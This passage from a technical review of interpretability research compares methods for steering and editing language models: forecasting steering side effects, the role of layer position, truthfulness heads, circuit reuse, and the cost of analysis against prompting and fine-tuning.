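A steering vector may change its target behaviour as intended but also alter others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes for 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at one middle layer per model, so depth could not account for differences between vectors. Another language model scored about 128,000 replies from each model on all 67 behaviours.

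On average, each working vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The effects were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

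Ong and colleagues instead estimate what happens to a steering vector over the next few layers. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies and fit two things to them. The first is a propagation map W, a linear regression that predicts activations four or five layers later from those at the steering layer. The second is a probe for each behaviour, which predicts its score from the later activations. The forecast for steering along v is:

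predicted side effect = probe · (W × v)

In an invented two-dimensional example, the steering vector is (1, 0), W maps it to (0.5, 0.8), and the probe for some other behaviour is (−0.2, 1). The probe's dot product with the original vector is −0.2, which predicts a decrease in that behaviour. Its dot product with the propagated vector is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, which predicts an increase.

Each method was tested on behaviours whose steering results had been held out. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a new steering vector, using the 37 to 46 behaviours with reliable probes.

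| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Adjusted cosine similarity | Steering vectors and ordinary activations | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Direct probe | Ordinary replies | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Propagation map | Ordinary replies | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Nearest neighbour | Earlier steering results | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

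The adjusted version of cosine similarity accounts for directions in which activations already vary a lot. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar vector with known side effects and predicts the same effects for the new vector. The propagation map beat every other method that needed no earlier steering, and it beat the direct probe on all three models, so following the vector through a few layers helps. The nearest-neighbour method gave the best forecasts, but collecting the earlier interventions it relies on took far more text than fitting the map.

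The map's advantage is less certain outside this test. When the new behaviour was the one affected by steering, adjusted cosine similarity did about as well as the map on both Gemma models. With all 67 behaviours included, the direct probe scored slightly higher than the map on Gemma-3-12B (0.319 against 0.299).

For people using steering, the two most practical questions are which behaviours will change most and in which direction. A simple rule, which ranks behaviours by their average change under other steering vectors, was better than the propagation map at predicting which would change most. Of the five behaviours the rule flagged for each vector, 42% to 54% were among the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the map. Some behaviours, such as giving examples and taking initiative, are easy to change whatever the vector. This rule, too, depends on earlier steering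 experiments.

The map did better at predicting the sign of side effects. Among its strongest predictions, the sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But ordinary cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, and a matched comparison showed no clear difference in accuracy between the two methods on any model. The evidence for the map is therefore stronger for ranking all of a vector's side effects than for predicting the sign of the largest ones.

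Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues also steered the model, recorded the real change in later activations and passed that change to the same probes. This raised the correlation on Gemma-3-12B from 0.393 to 0.447 but slightly lowered it on the other two models. A better map would therefore help only a little without better ways to recognise behaviours in the activations.

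They also tested a common safety check, which treats a vector as unlikely to affect refusal if it has low cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models, so the check could give false reassurance.

### Signals read during steering

Some internal signals can be measured only after the model starts generating steered text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards nine concepts, including London, anger and weddings. They always intervened at layer 12 and generated 30 tokens after the words "I think". Two commercial language models rated each text for how well it expressed the concept and how coherent it was, and the outcome was the product of the concept and coherence ratings.

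One signal is the branching factor, calculated from the model's probabilities for the next token:

branching factor = exp(entropy)

The branching factor is 4 if four tokens each have a probability of 25%, and close to 1 if one token is almost certain. Jafari and colleagues average it over the generated text. For their second signal, they pass the steering vector and the model's activations through the unembedding, then use KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions, to check whether steering brings the resulting distributions closer together.

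The second signal can distinguish cases that look alike on the first. In two examples with Gemma-2-9B and the concept of Christianity, the branching factor followed nearly the same course, but the activations moved towards the words the steering vector promotes only in the example that scored higher (0.22 versus 0.11). Jafari and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples do not show how common it is.

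Jafari and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict two judges' ratings from both signals and the steering strength. On held-out settings, it reached an R² of 0.47 for one judge and 0.54 for the other. These values are far higher than the near-zero R² for predicting feature strengths from SAE geometry, but the task is much easier because the signals summarise all 30 tokens of the text that the judges rate. The experiment therefore does not test the paper's claim that the signals can predict steering effectiveness before full generation.

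Steering strength is known in advance and may account for much of the R². Without steering, the text will rarely mention London, and very strong steering may make it incoherent. The paper gives no result for a model that uses strength alone, or strength together with the concept and steering method, so it is unclear how much the internal signals contribute.

Readings of this kind could still save computation if they worked after the first few tokens. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from hidden states whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model generates a full reply. Someone could use a reading taken a few tokens into a steered reply to decide whether to stop and try another strength, but not to choose the first strength.

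## Why position predicts so much

A layer number has often predicted outcomes as well as measurements designed for the purpose do, except when researchers compared cases within one layer. This is surprising because the number contains no information about the particular fact, concept or sample that a researcher wants to change. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

### Edits that overrule stored facts

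Hase and colleagues' explanation is that information about a fact builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer might override what earlier or later layers write. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. Tracing may then correctly locate a fact, while ROME succeeds at almost any layer that leaves later layers to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. If so, edits should work across a wide range of layers and fail at the very end, as in GPT-J.

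They also point out a difficulty with the hypothesis. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where new information enters ought to matter. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

Later work suggests that edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The mask sets the same positions in the edited matrix to zero for every fact. On GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the matrix this way made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of ROME edits outside the mask's training data. The mask could not have restored those facts if ROME had erased them.

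In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block added 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 normally. Attention in later layers picked up this signal, while later MLP blocks still processed the original fact much as before. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when it made edits with the mask already in place. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also found that attention in the middle-to-late layers did most to promote the new answer. But it found that attention and MLP blocks in the middle layers suppressed the old answer, so the edit may partly disturb the original pathway.

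An edit could override other layers by making its own layer's output larger than theirs. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and compared the lengths of the vectors that its blocks add to the residual stream. Layer 8 originally supplied about 1% of the total. After editing, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT had edited together supplied 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and attribute the success of such edits to it.

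Another of their results suggests that edits can hold without large growth in the edited matrices. When they added a penalty on this growth to MEMIT, the share of edits that still held after all 10,000 had been made rose from 49.7% to 85.7%. An edit can also override other layers through its direction, by moving the residual stream towards the new answer without increasing its norm much.

### Computation after the change

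A change to an early layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, and those layers can shrink or magnify it. A change to one of the last layers acts almost directly on the choice of token.

In several experiments, later layers shrank a change made in an earlier one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that layers often cancel part of what the previous layer added. Strengthening one layer's output strengthened the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered diffusion language models and found that later layers undid most of a change made at layer 6, unless the change was extreme.

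The amount of correction also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured the angle at which activations near the output changed markedly. Small rotations had little effect. Rotations towards directions built from contrasting prompts, as steering vectors are, took effect more easily than rotations towards mixtures of two such directions. The difference was modest, as their fitted curve implies that a mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger. Random directions showed no such difference. Later layers therefore seem to correct changes less when those changes lie along directions that the model uses, and the number of remaining layers does not account for this.

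Other experiments show early damage growing. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disrupted a 40-layer model with noise, one layer at a time. Average accuracy was 20.2% when the first layer was disrupted and 71.9% when the last was. In a similar experiment, however, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) found layers 1 to 5 more robust than later ones. The results may conflict because models differ. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) followed the effects of typos and similar input errors through several models. In some, the disturbance peaked early and the middle layers absorbed it. In others, it grew towards the output, and this pattern was stronger in larger models of the same family.

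A more regular pattern appears when researchers consider both the layer and the token. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "Four months from January is". Their input-centred intervention moved the activation at "January" towards the average activation for another month. Their output-centred intervention moved the activation at the prompt's last token from the average for prompts answered "May" towards the average for prompts answered "June". They measured how far each intervention shifted the model's preference from the old answer to the new one.

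Input-centred interventions worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output-centred ones in the last third, with a sharp transition between them. The pattern was the same for days of the week and hours of the clock. By the late layers, attention has probably already copied the relevant information from the word "January", so changing that word's activation comes too late. This would explain why ROME, which acts at the subject of a sentence, works in early and middle layers, while steering towards a particular next word works best near the final layer. A position rule should therefore specify a token as well as a layer.

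### Activations that grow with depth

Steering strength does not mean the same thing at every layer, because the residual stream gets longer as blocks add to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the reason. If every block's output has the same length and the outputs are at right angles to one another, then

length after n blocks = √n × length of one output

After 4 blocks the stream is twice as long as one block's output, and after 64 blocks it is eight times as long. A steering vector of fixed length is therefore four times smaller relative to the stream after 64 blocks than after 4. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the stream grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B over the layers it analysed. In Qwen3-8B, a vector with 22% of the stream's length at the start of those layers would have 5% at the end.

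This growth may help explain why position rules agree so well with similarity scores in pruning. Under the same assumptions, the fifth block turns the stream by about 27 degrees and the 65th by about 7 degrees, although both write vectors of equal length. If each block were treated as a layer, Block Influence would fall from 0.11 to 0.008. Late layers can therefore look unimportant just because the stream is already large when it reaches them. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) likewise attributes unequal influence between layers to this growth and proposes a design to counter it.

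However, growth makes it harder to explain why steering succeeds at late layers, because it weakens the effect of a fixed-size steering vector there. Some other factor must more than offset the vector's smaller relative size.

Direction is probably part of the answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, 2026) studied questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly as originally worded but wrongly when reworded. At layer 54 of 64, they changed the attention block's output along the difference between the two wordings. This corrected 13 of 27 failures, while matched random directions corrected none in 108 attempts. Haim and McNamee also changed either the direction of an activation or its length, but not both. Output-centred changes of direction still worked in late layers, while changes of length had almost no effect at any depth. Doubling the length of the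 final vector would turn token scores of 12 and 9 into 24 and 18, which would make the model more certain without changing its top token.

### Many places that work

Redundancy is a broader explanation than overriding. If many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour, finding the set a model uses does not show which set is best to change. The unlearning experiment fits this explanation, since targeting random regions worked as well as targeting the region with the planted knowledge.

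Park and Jo compared causal tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two diffusion language models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked both in the localized layers and in later layers where tracing effects were weak. Causal tracing, the removal of MLP blocks and a gradient-based method gave closely matching results for where Dream recalls facts, so poor localization is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

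The best layer to edit can also vary between facts without the choice mattering very much. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) edited 82 facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and measured how far each edit differed from the change that another language would need. For Hindi, the best of the seven layers tested ranged from 4 to 24, depending on the fact, and no single layer was best for more than 27 facts. Yet choosing the best layer for each fact with hindsight reduced the average mismatch for German only from 0.864 to 0.774.

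### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful intervention shows where a behaviour is located. They started with inference-time intervention (ITI), a published method that makes a model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

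ITI trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to tell truthful answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head, it takes the difference between the mean activations for truthful and false answers, scales this vector, and adds it at every token the model generates. Judge models rate the replies for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score is the product of the two ratings, because a model could avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

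Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random selections of 16 heads, calculating new steering vectors for each selection. The probed heads scored far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But the random heads may have failed because of their vectors. ITI uses the same activations to select the heads and to build the vectors, so a head with a poor probe probably gets a poor vector too. The result may therefore be weaker evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads than the usual standard would suggest.

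To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible intervention at each location. They paired truthful and false answers to the same question and trained the model to favour the truthful one by a set margin, using an objective called IPO. When the training could change the output of every head, the model became both truthful and informative, far more so than with ITI. They then restricted the training to selected heads. At each layer, it adds this to the residual stream:

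change = (a · o) × Wb

Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, W is the matrix that writes that output to the residual stream, and a and b are vectors learned in training. The vector b acts as the steering vector and is zero for every unselected head. The product a · o sets the steering strength for each input.

With this intervention, the 16 probed heads did about as well as training on every head. But the same random heads that had failed under ITI often did just as well. The large difference in the first experiment came from the quality of the intervention, so it was not evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads.

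Sixteen heads may be enough to induce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch optimised a separate intervention on each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these interventions were as effective as training on every head, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the same share held across the whole model, about 200 heads would be this effective individually, although 24 is a small sample.

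The single-head result is limited because the intervention writes through one head but its strength depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so it can use information that the one head lacks. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only ranks given answers. The study covers only one behaviour in one model.

Location seems to matter more when the intervention is crude. ROME optimises a new value for every fact and works at most layers of GPT-J. A difference-of-means vector isn't optimised this way, and in Billa's experiments it worked at only a few layers.

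### Finding information and finding a lever

Hase and colleagues also argue that tracing shows where activations contain information about a fact during a forward pass, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. If so, an edit's success or failure does not show whether a localization is correct.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* found this kind of mismatch in models that fail on questions with typos. The layers where typos changed activations most, the layers where restoring clean activations helped most, and the best layers for a trained repair were all different. Using the first two to choose where to repair did net harm, because repairs in the early layers also disturbed every later layer and broke answers that had been correct. The deepest layers were consistently the safest place for a repair.

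Researchers select a circuit's components by their effect on the output, so circuits might seem more useful for choosing where to intervene. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and is unique to that task. They covered six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used an attribution method to find the most important 10% of components. They included a component in the task's circuit if it ranked in that top 10% for at least half of the examples.

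Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set components to zero and compared the damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The table gives median reuse and the average specificity gap for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Components | Reuse, EAP-IG (%) | Reuse, RelP (%) | Specificity gap, EAP-IG (points) | Specificity gap, RelP (points) |
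|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6 | 78.4 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent, but under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. A comparison with random sets alone would therefore have made these circuits look like successful localizations, although many of their components matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Knowing which components matter for every task is not much more useful than a structural rule for deciding how to change one behaviour.

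Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but they vary so much between examples that the task's circuit poorly predicts which neurons are involved in a new example. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

The circuit found also depends on the method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined components (heads and blocks), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

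Removing a whole MLP block is much less targeted than a ROME edit or a steering vector, so a narrow change inside a shared block might still affect only one behaviour. Li and Subramani say their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space.

### How layer wins on R²

Part of the success of position is arithmetic. If a finer predictor has the same correlation r with outcomes inside every layer, adding it to a regression that already contains the layer raises R² by

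gain = r² × (1 − R² for layer)

If outcomes have a variance of 90 between layers and 10 within them, layer has an R² of 0.90. A predictor with a within-layer correlation of 0.7, which would be excellent, adds only 0.049 to that R². If a few layers that nobody would choose are left out, so that the variance between layers falls to 5, layer's R² drops to 0.33 and the same predictor adds 0.33. The finer predictor now looks as useful as layer, even though its within-layer correlation is still 0.7. The layers researchers choose to test can therefore make position look like a better or worse predictor.

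For ROME's rewrite scores on GPT-J, even a perfect predictor of differences between facts could have added only 0.053 to the R² that layer achieved alone. But causal tracing also predicted little where layer left more to explain. For side effects on neighbouring subjects, layer left almost 99% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for only about half a percentage point of it. Tracing did better than layer in one case, when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer to strengthen a known fact, but it explained only 1.2% of the variance in paraphrase scores and layer explained 0.5%, both too little to be useful in practice.

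Noise in the tracing scores, which shift with wording in *KnowledgeDebugger*, could explain some of tracing's failure. If only a quarter of the variance in the scores reflects the fact itself, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Averaging the scores over many wordings would reduce the noise. If the averaged scores predicted success within a layer, noise in the original scores would explain the failure. If they still did not, the explanation would have to be overriding, redundancy or a real difference between the two questions.

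### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Optimising the intervention at every location would help separate redundancy from the different-questions account. Redundancy predicts that most locations will become about equally good, as random heads did for truthfulness. If some locations stay clearly better and localization doesn't identify them, then locating information and finding a good place to intervene are separate problems. The same experiment could test the role of position by checking whether the better locations are at similar depths. Wang and Veitch's 24 single heads would be an easy place to start.

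Repeating the mask experiment with edits at many layers, including layers far from where tracing places the fact, would test for overriding. If the old answer returned regardless of which layer was edited, overriding would explain why the choice of layer matters so little. Repeating the experiment with a limit on the size of the edit would show whether overriding other layers depends on a strong signal.

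Researchers could separate the effects of norm growth and remaining computation by rotating activations by the same angle at every layer, which keeps the relative size of the change constant. Any differences between layers would then have a cause other than norm growth. They could also use the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which rescales the residual stream to keep its length roughly constant. A fixed steering strength should then produce about the same relative change at every layer.

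Remaining computation could mean either the number of layers left or what those layers have learned to do. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares models that can separate the two, because they have the same final depth and width but were trained differently. Some had their full depth from the start, while others grew during training as the researchers inserted copies of middle layers. On a task about tracking the values of variables, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at full depth nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, but the grown ones kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more, so pruning the deepest layers should work less well on them.

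Nobody seems to have compared steering or editing across these models. If the best layer were the same in both kinds, the number of remaining layers would be enough to explain its position. If it differed, a position rule would depend on how a model was trained, and researchers would have to recheck it for each new training method.

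## Does better control repay the cost of interpretability?

A position rule takes almost no work to apply, so interpretability has to beat such rules by enough to justify the extra work of analysis. Many researchers expect it to. Barez and colleagues write in their November 2026 review of the field that studying a network's internal mechanisms can give both a richer understanding of the network and more reliable control over it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues call intervention a fundamental goal of interpretability and propose judging its methods by how well they can change a model's behaviour.

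In the best-known demonstration of such control, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude, which then kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the demonstration was qualitative, with no systematic measurement or comparison with other methods.

### The argument from control

Better control justifies the work of interpretability only if understanding a model improves forecasts of what an intervention will do, better forecasts lead people to choose better interventions, and the improvement is worth more than the resources the analysis uses.

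Each premise can fail even if the others hold. Causal tracing gives information about where a model recalls facts, but it barely predicted which edits would succeed. Even a perfect prediction of the best layer would have helped ROME little on GPT-J, because edits worked at almost every layer tested. Where the choice of layer does matter, trying them all may take less work than analysing the model.

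### What a forecast is worth

A simple account of the value is:

value = number of decisions × gain over the best cheap rule − cost of the analysis

The gain can be a better outcome or fewer trials, but it must be measured in the same unit as the cost, such as money or hours of computing. A decision is a choice that someone has to make anew, so choosing one layer that works for 10,000 edits counts as one decision.

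If a model has 32 layers and testing an intervention at one layer takes six minutes, trying every layer takes 3.2 hours. Even a perfect predictor of the best layer would leave one run to do, so it would save at most 3.1 hours. If the analysis behind the predictor takes 20 hours and has to be repeated for every model, it always takes more time than it saves. If a single 200-hour analysis produced such a predictor for all similar models, the total time saved would exceed 200 hours by the 65th model.

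Comparing against a search of every layer overstates the savings, because that search is rarely the best low-compute alternative. For someone who would otherwise test five layers around the middle, a score that picks the layer saves at most four runs. In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, choosing a better layer than a fixed late one could add only 3%. Real scores are also imperfect, and the alignment score in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* saved about 5.5 trials per search.

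The savings are larger when each trial takes longer. If each pruned model needs ten hours of repair before anyone can judge it, avoiding the 31 runs saves 310 hours.

The answer also changes when people have to choose several layers together. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight of 32 layers to prune. A step-by-step search, which picks the best single layer and then keeps adding the best one to prune alongside those already chosen, needs only 228 runs. But it can miss layers that are good to prune only in combination, so an accurate theory of how layers interact could be far more useful than a ranking of single layers.

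Forecasts could be most valuable when nobody can test the outcome beforehand. For example, a developer can't try every prompt that users will write after release, or every dataset that somebody might use to restore unlearned knowledge. In such cases, a forecast can be worth more than the trials it saves. But it is also hard to check for the same reason, except through substitute tests such as deliberate relearning.

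*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, one branch of the field. If a year of one person's work costs $200,000, the branch costs $6 million to $12 million a year. At an assumed $3 an hour for a graphics card, a perfect choice of layer in the example saves about $9, so breaking even would take roughly 650,000 to 1.3 million such choices a year. The field has aims beyond avoiding layer searches, but these figures suggest that any case for interpretability based on better control has to rest on better outcomes.

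### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

People can also change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it, neither of which requires knowledge of its internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these options with interpretability methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and steered the model towards each concept while the model answered ordinary instructions.

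A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the instruction and how fluent they were. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes it zero. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers. LoReFT fine-tunes small changes to a model's activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

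| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer. The detection column is relevant to whether understanding leads to control, because better detection did not always come with better steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector, but steering along its direction worked worse than steering with an SAE feature. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

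Bhalla and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga. Their probes classified every training and test sentence correctly but steered poorly, which they attribute to incidental patterns in the training sentences. They got better results with the logit lens, by raising a word's score at an intermediate layer and converting the result back into an activation. This produced the wanted topic about half the time with little loss of coherence, but prompting still gave a better trade-off between the two.

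Poor labels may explain part of the SAEs' low score. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled the features of existing SAEs by comparing when they were active with the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, steering with these features came close to LoRA's published AxBench score. But the paper kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, while AxBench sets the concepts in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels and still outscored SAE steering.

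The resources required differ too. Jørgensen and Hansen needed up to 24 hours on one H100 node for most forums, not counting SAE training. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 to generate each training example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. They do, however, cite a report that SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in code.

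Fine-tuning may be a stronger competitor than the original AxBench results suggest. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA reached 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B with a carefully chosen learning rate, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench for the same model.

These comparisons only concern steering. Prompting can't make a model smaller, and hiding knowledge with a prompt doesn't remove it from the weights.

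### Learning from how prompting works

One 2026 result fits the argument from control well. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what prompting does inside a model and used the answer to build a better steering method. They took replies that a model had written under a steering instruction and computed its activations on the same text with and without that instruction. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method therefore adjusts the push:

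steered activation = activation + α × strength × steering vector

A small probe calculates the steering strength from the current activation. The most successful version is trained to make the steered activations resemble those produced by prompting. The table compares this version with a constant strength on the AxBench concepts for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
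| One layer, constant strength | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, strength set for each token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| All layers, constant strength | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| All layers, strength set for each token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The full method beat prompting on both models. The finding about tokens explains only part of this, since setting the strength for each token added at most 0.09, while acting on all layers added between 0.15 and 0.50. A layer predictor would be useless here because the method acts on every layer. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce the steering vectors, reached 1.091 on the larger model without a similar study of prompting.

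On a test of formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections, the best steering method was more accurate than prompting on two models and less accurate on two others. Combining steering with prompting helped more. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised accuracy from 85.7% with prompting alone to 93.1%, and coherence hardly changed.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, for a much wider set of side effects, such as losses in mathematics and knowledge, social bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Every activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. On Gemma-2-2B, the all-layer method raised the concept rating more than prompting did (1.31 points against 0.96), but it also lowered relevance more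 (0.48 points against 0.11).

The average weights eleven measures equally, so a user who cares mostly about the concept might still prefer steering, whose strength can also be adjusted. But with instructions in four other languages, prompting kept all of its overall improvement on Gemma-2-2B, while the all-layer method kept 92% and difference of means kept 46%.

Yang and colleagues also found that trained interventions generally had a better trade-off than directions taken straight from activations or SAEs. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's result on truthfulness, where optimising the intervention mattered much more than choosing the right attention heads.

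### Thirty-six models

If a mechanistic finding holds for only a few models, researchers have to repeat the analysis on each new model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods compress the worked examples in a prompt into a vector, so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of attention heads that earlier interventions have linked to the task, while a task vector is the activation at one layer.

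The benchmark was each model's accuracy with five worked examples in its prompt. With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of that accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations. A search over layers, numbers of heads and strengths raised that share to 52%. Task vectors reached the 90% threshold in 35% of combinations, even with the best layer for each case.

The search improved results far more than one would expect from the default recipe, partly because the recipe is based on the assumption that a few heads are enough. For naming capital cities, the vector did not work in Mistral-7B with fewer than 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

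The third method, DoLa, relies on the logit-lens observation that factual knowledge develops gradually over the layers. It favours tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one. DoLa raised the first Llama 7B model's score from 0.41 to 0.52 on a measure of how much probability TruthfulQA's correct answers receive. Llama 2 7B's score barely changed, and Qwen 2 72B's fell from 0.63 to 0.46. In several of the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both rose sharply at the same late layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones did little to distinguish true answers from false ones.

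Structural facts didn't explain the failures either. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and layer count, head count and width had no clear relationship to whether a model could be steered. For a method like this, it is hard to replace trial runs on the model itself with a general rule based on structure or mechanism.

### Where the position rules came from

Defenders of interpretability can reply that position rules summarize its findings. Someone who edits at the last subject token benefits from causal tracing without running it. If so, the analysis would be well worth the effort, because researchers do it once and everyone can reuse the result.

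The history supports the reply most strongly for that token rule and less strongly for the choice of early-to-middle layers that later papers copied. But the ROME team could have found both rules through its search over layers and tokens, without tracing. Tracing therefore deserves more credit for suggesting where to look than for the rules' later success.

Other rules, such as dropping the deepest layers in pruning, mostly came from measurements and trials. The middle-layer rule for steering has a similar history. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) uses layer 32 of a 64-layer model because earlier papers had found that steering usually works best at half depth. One paper it cites, AxBench, tested only two layers per model. Difference of means did better at the shallower layer in both models, but each layer had its own list of concepts, so the difference may be due to the concepts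 rather than the depth.

Convenience also influences which layer researchers use. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both Gemma models to match earlier methods, although that layer is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

The reply also implies that past successes leave new research less to gain from finding a better layer. Once a finding becomes a rule that people can apply without repeating the analysis, the next analysis has to improve on that rule.

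### Durability and side effects

Another reply is that knowing the mechanism matters most for effects that researchers seldom measure, such as whether an edit will last and what else it will affect. Mechanistic findings might predict these effects even when a structural rule is enough to make the edit work at first.

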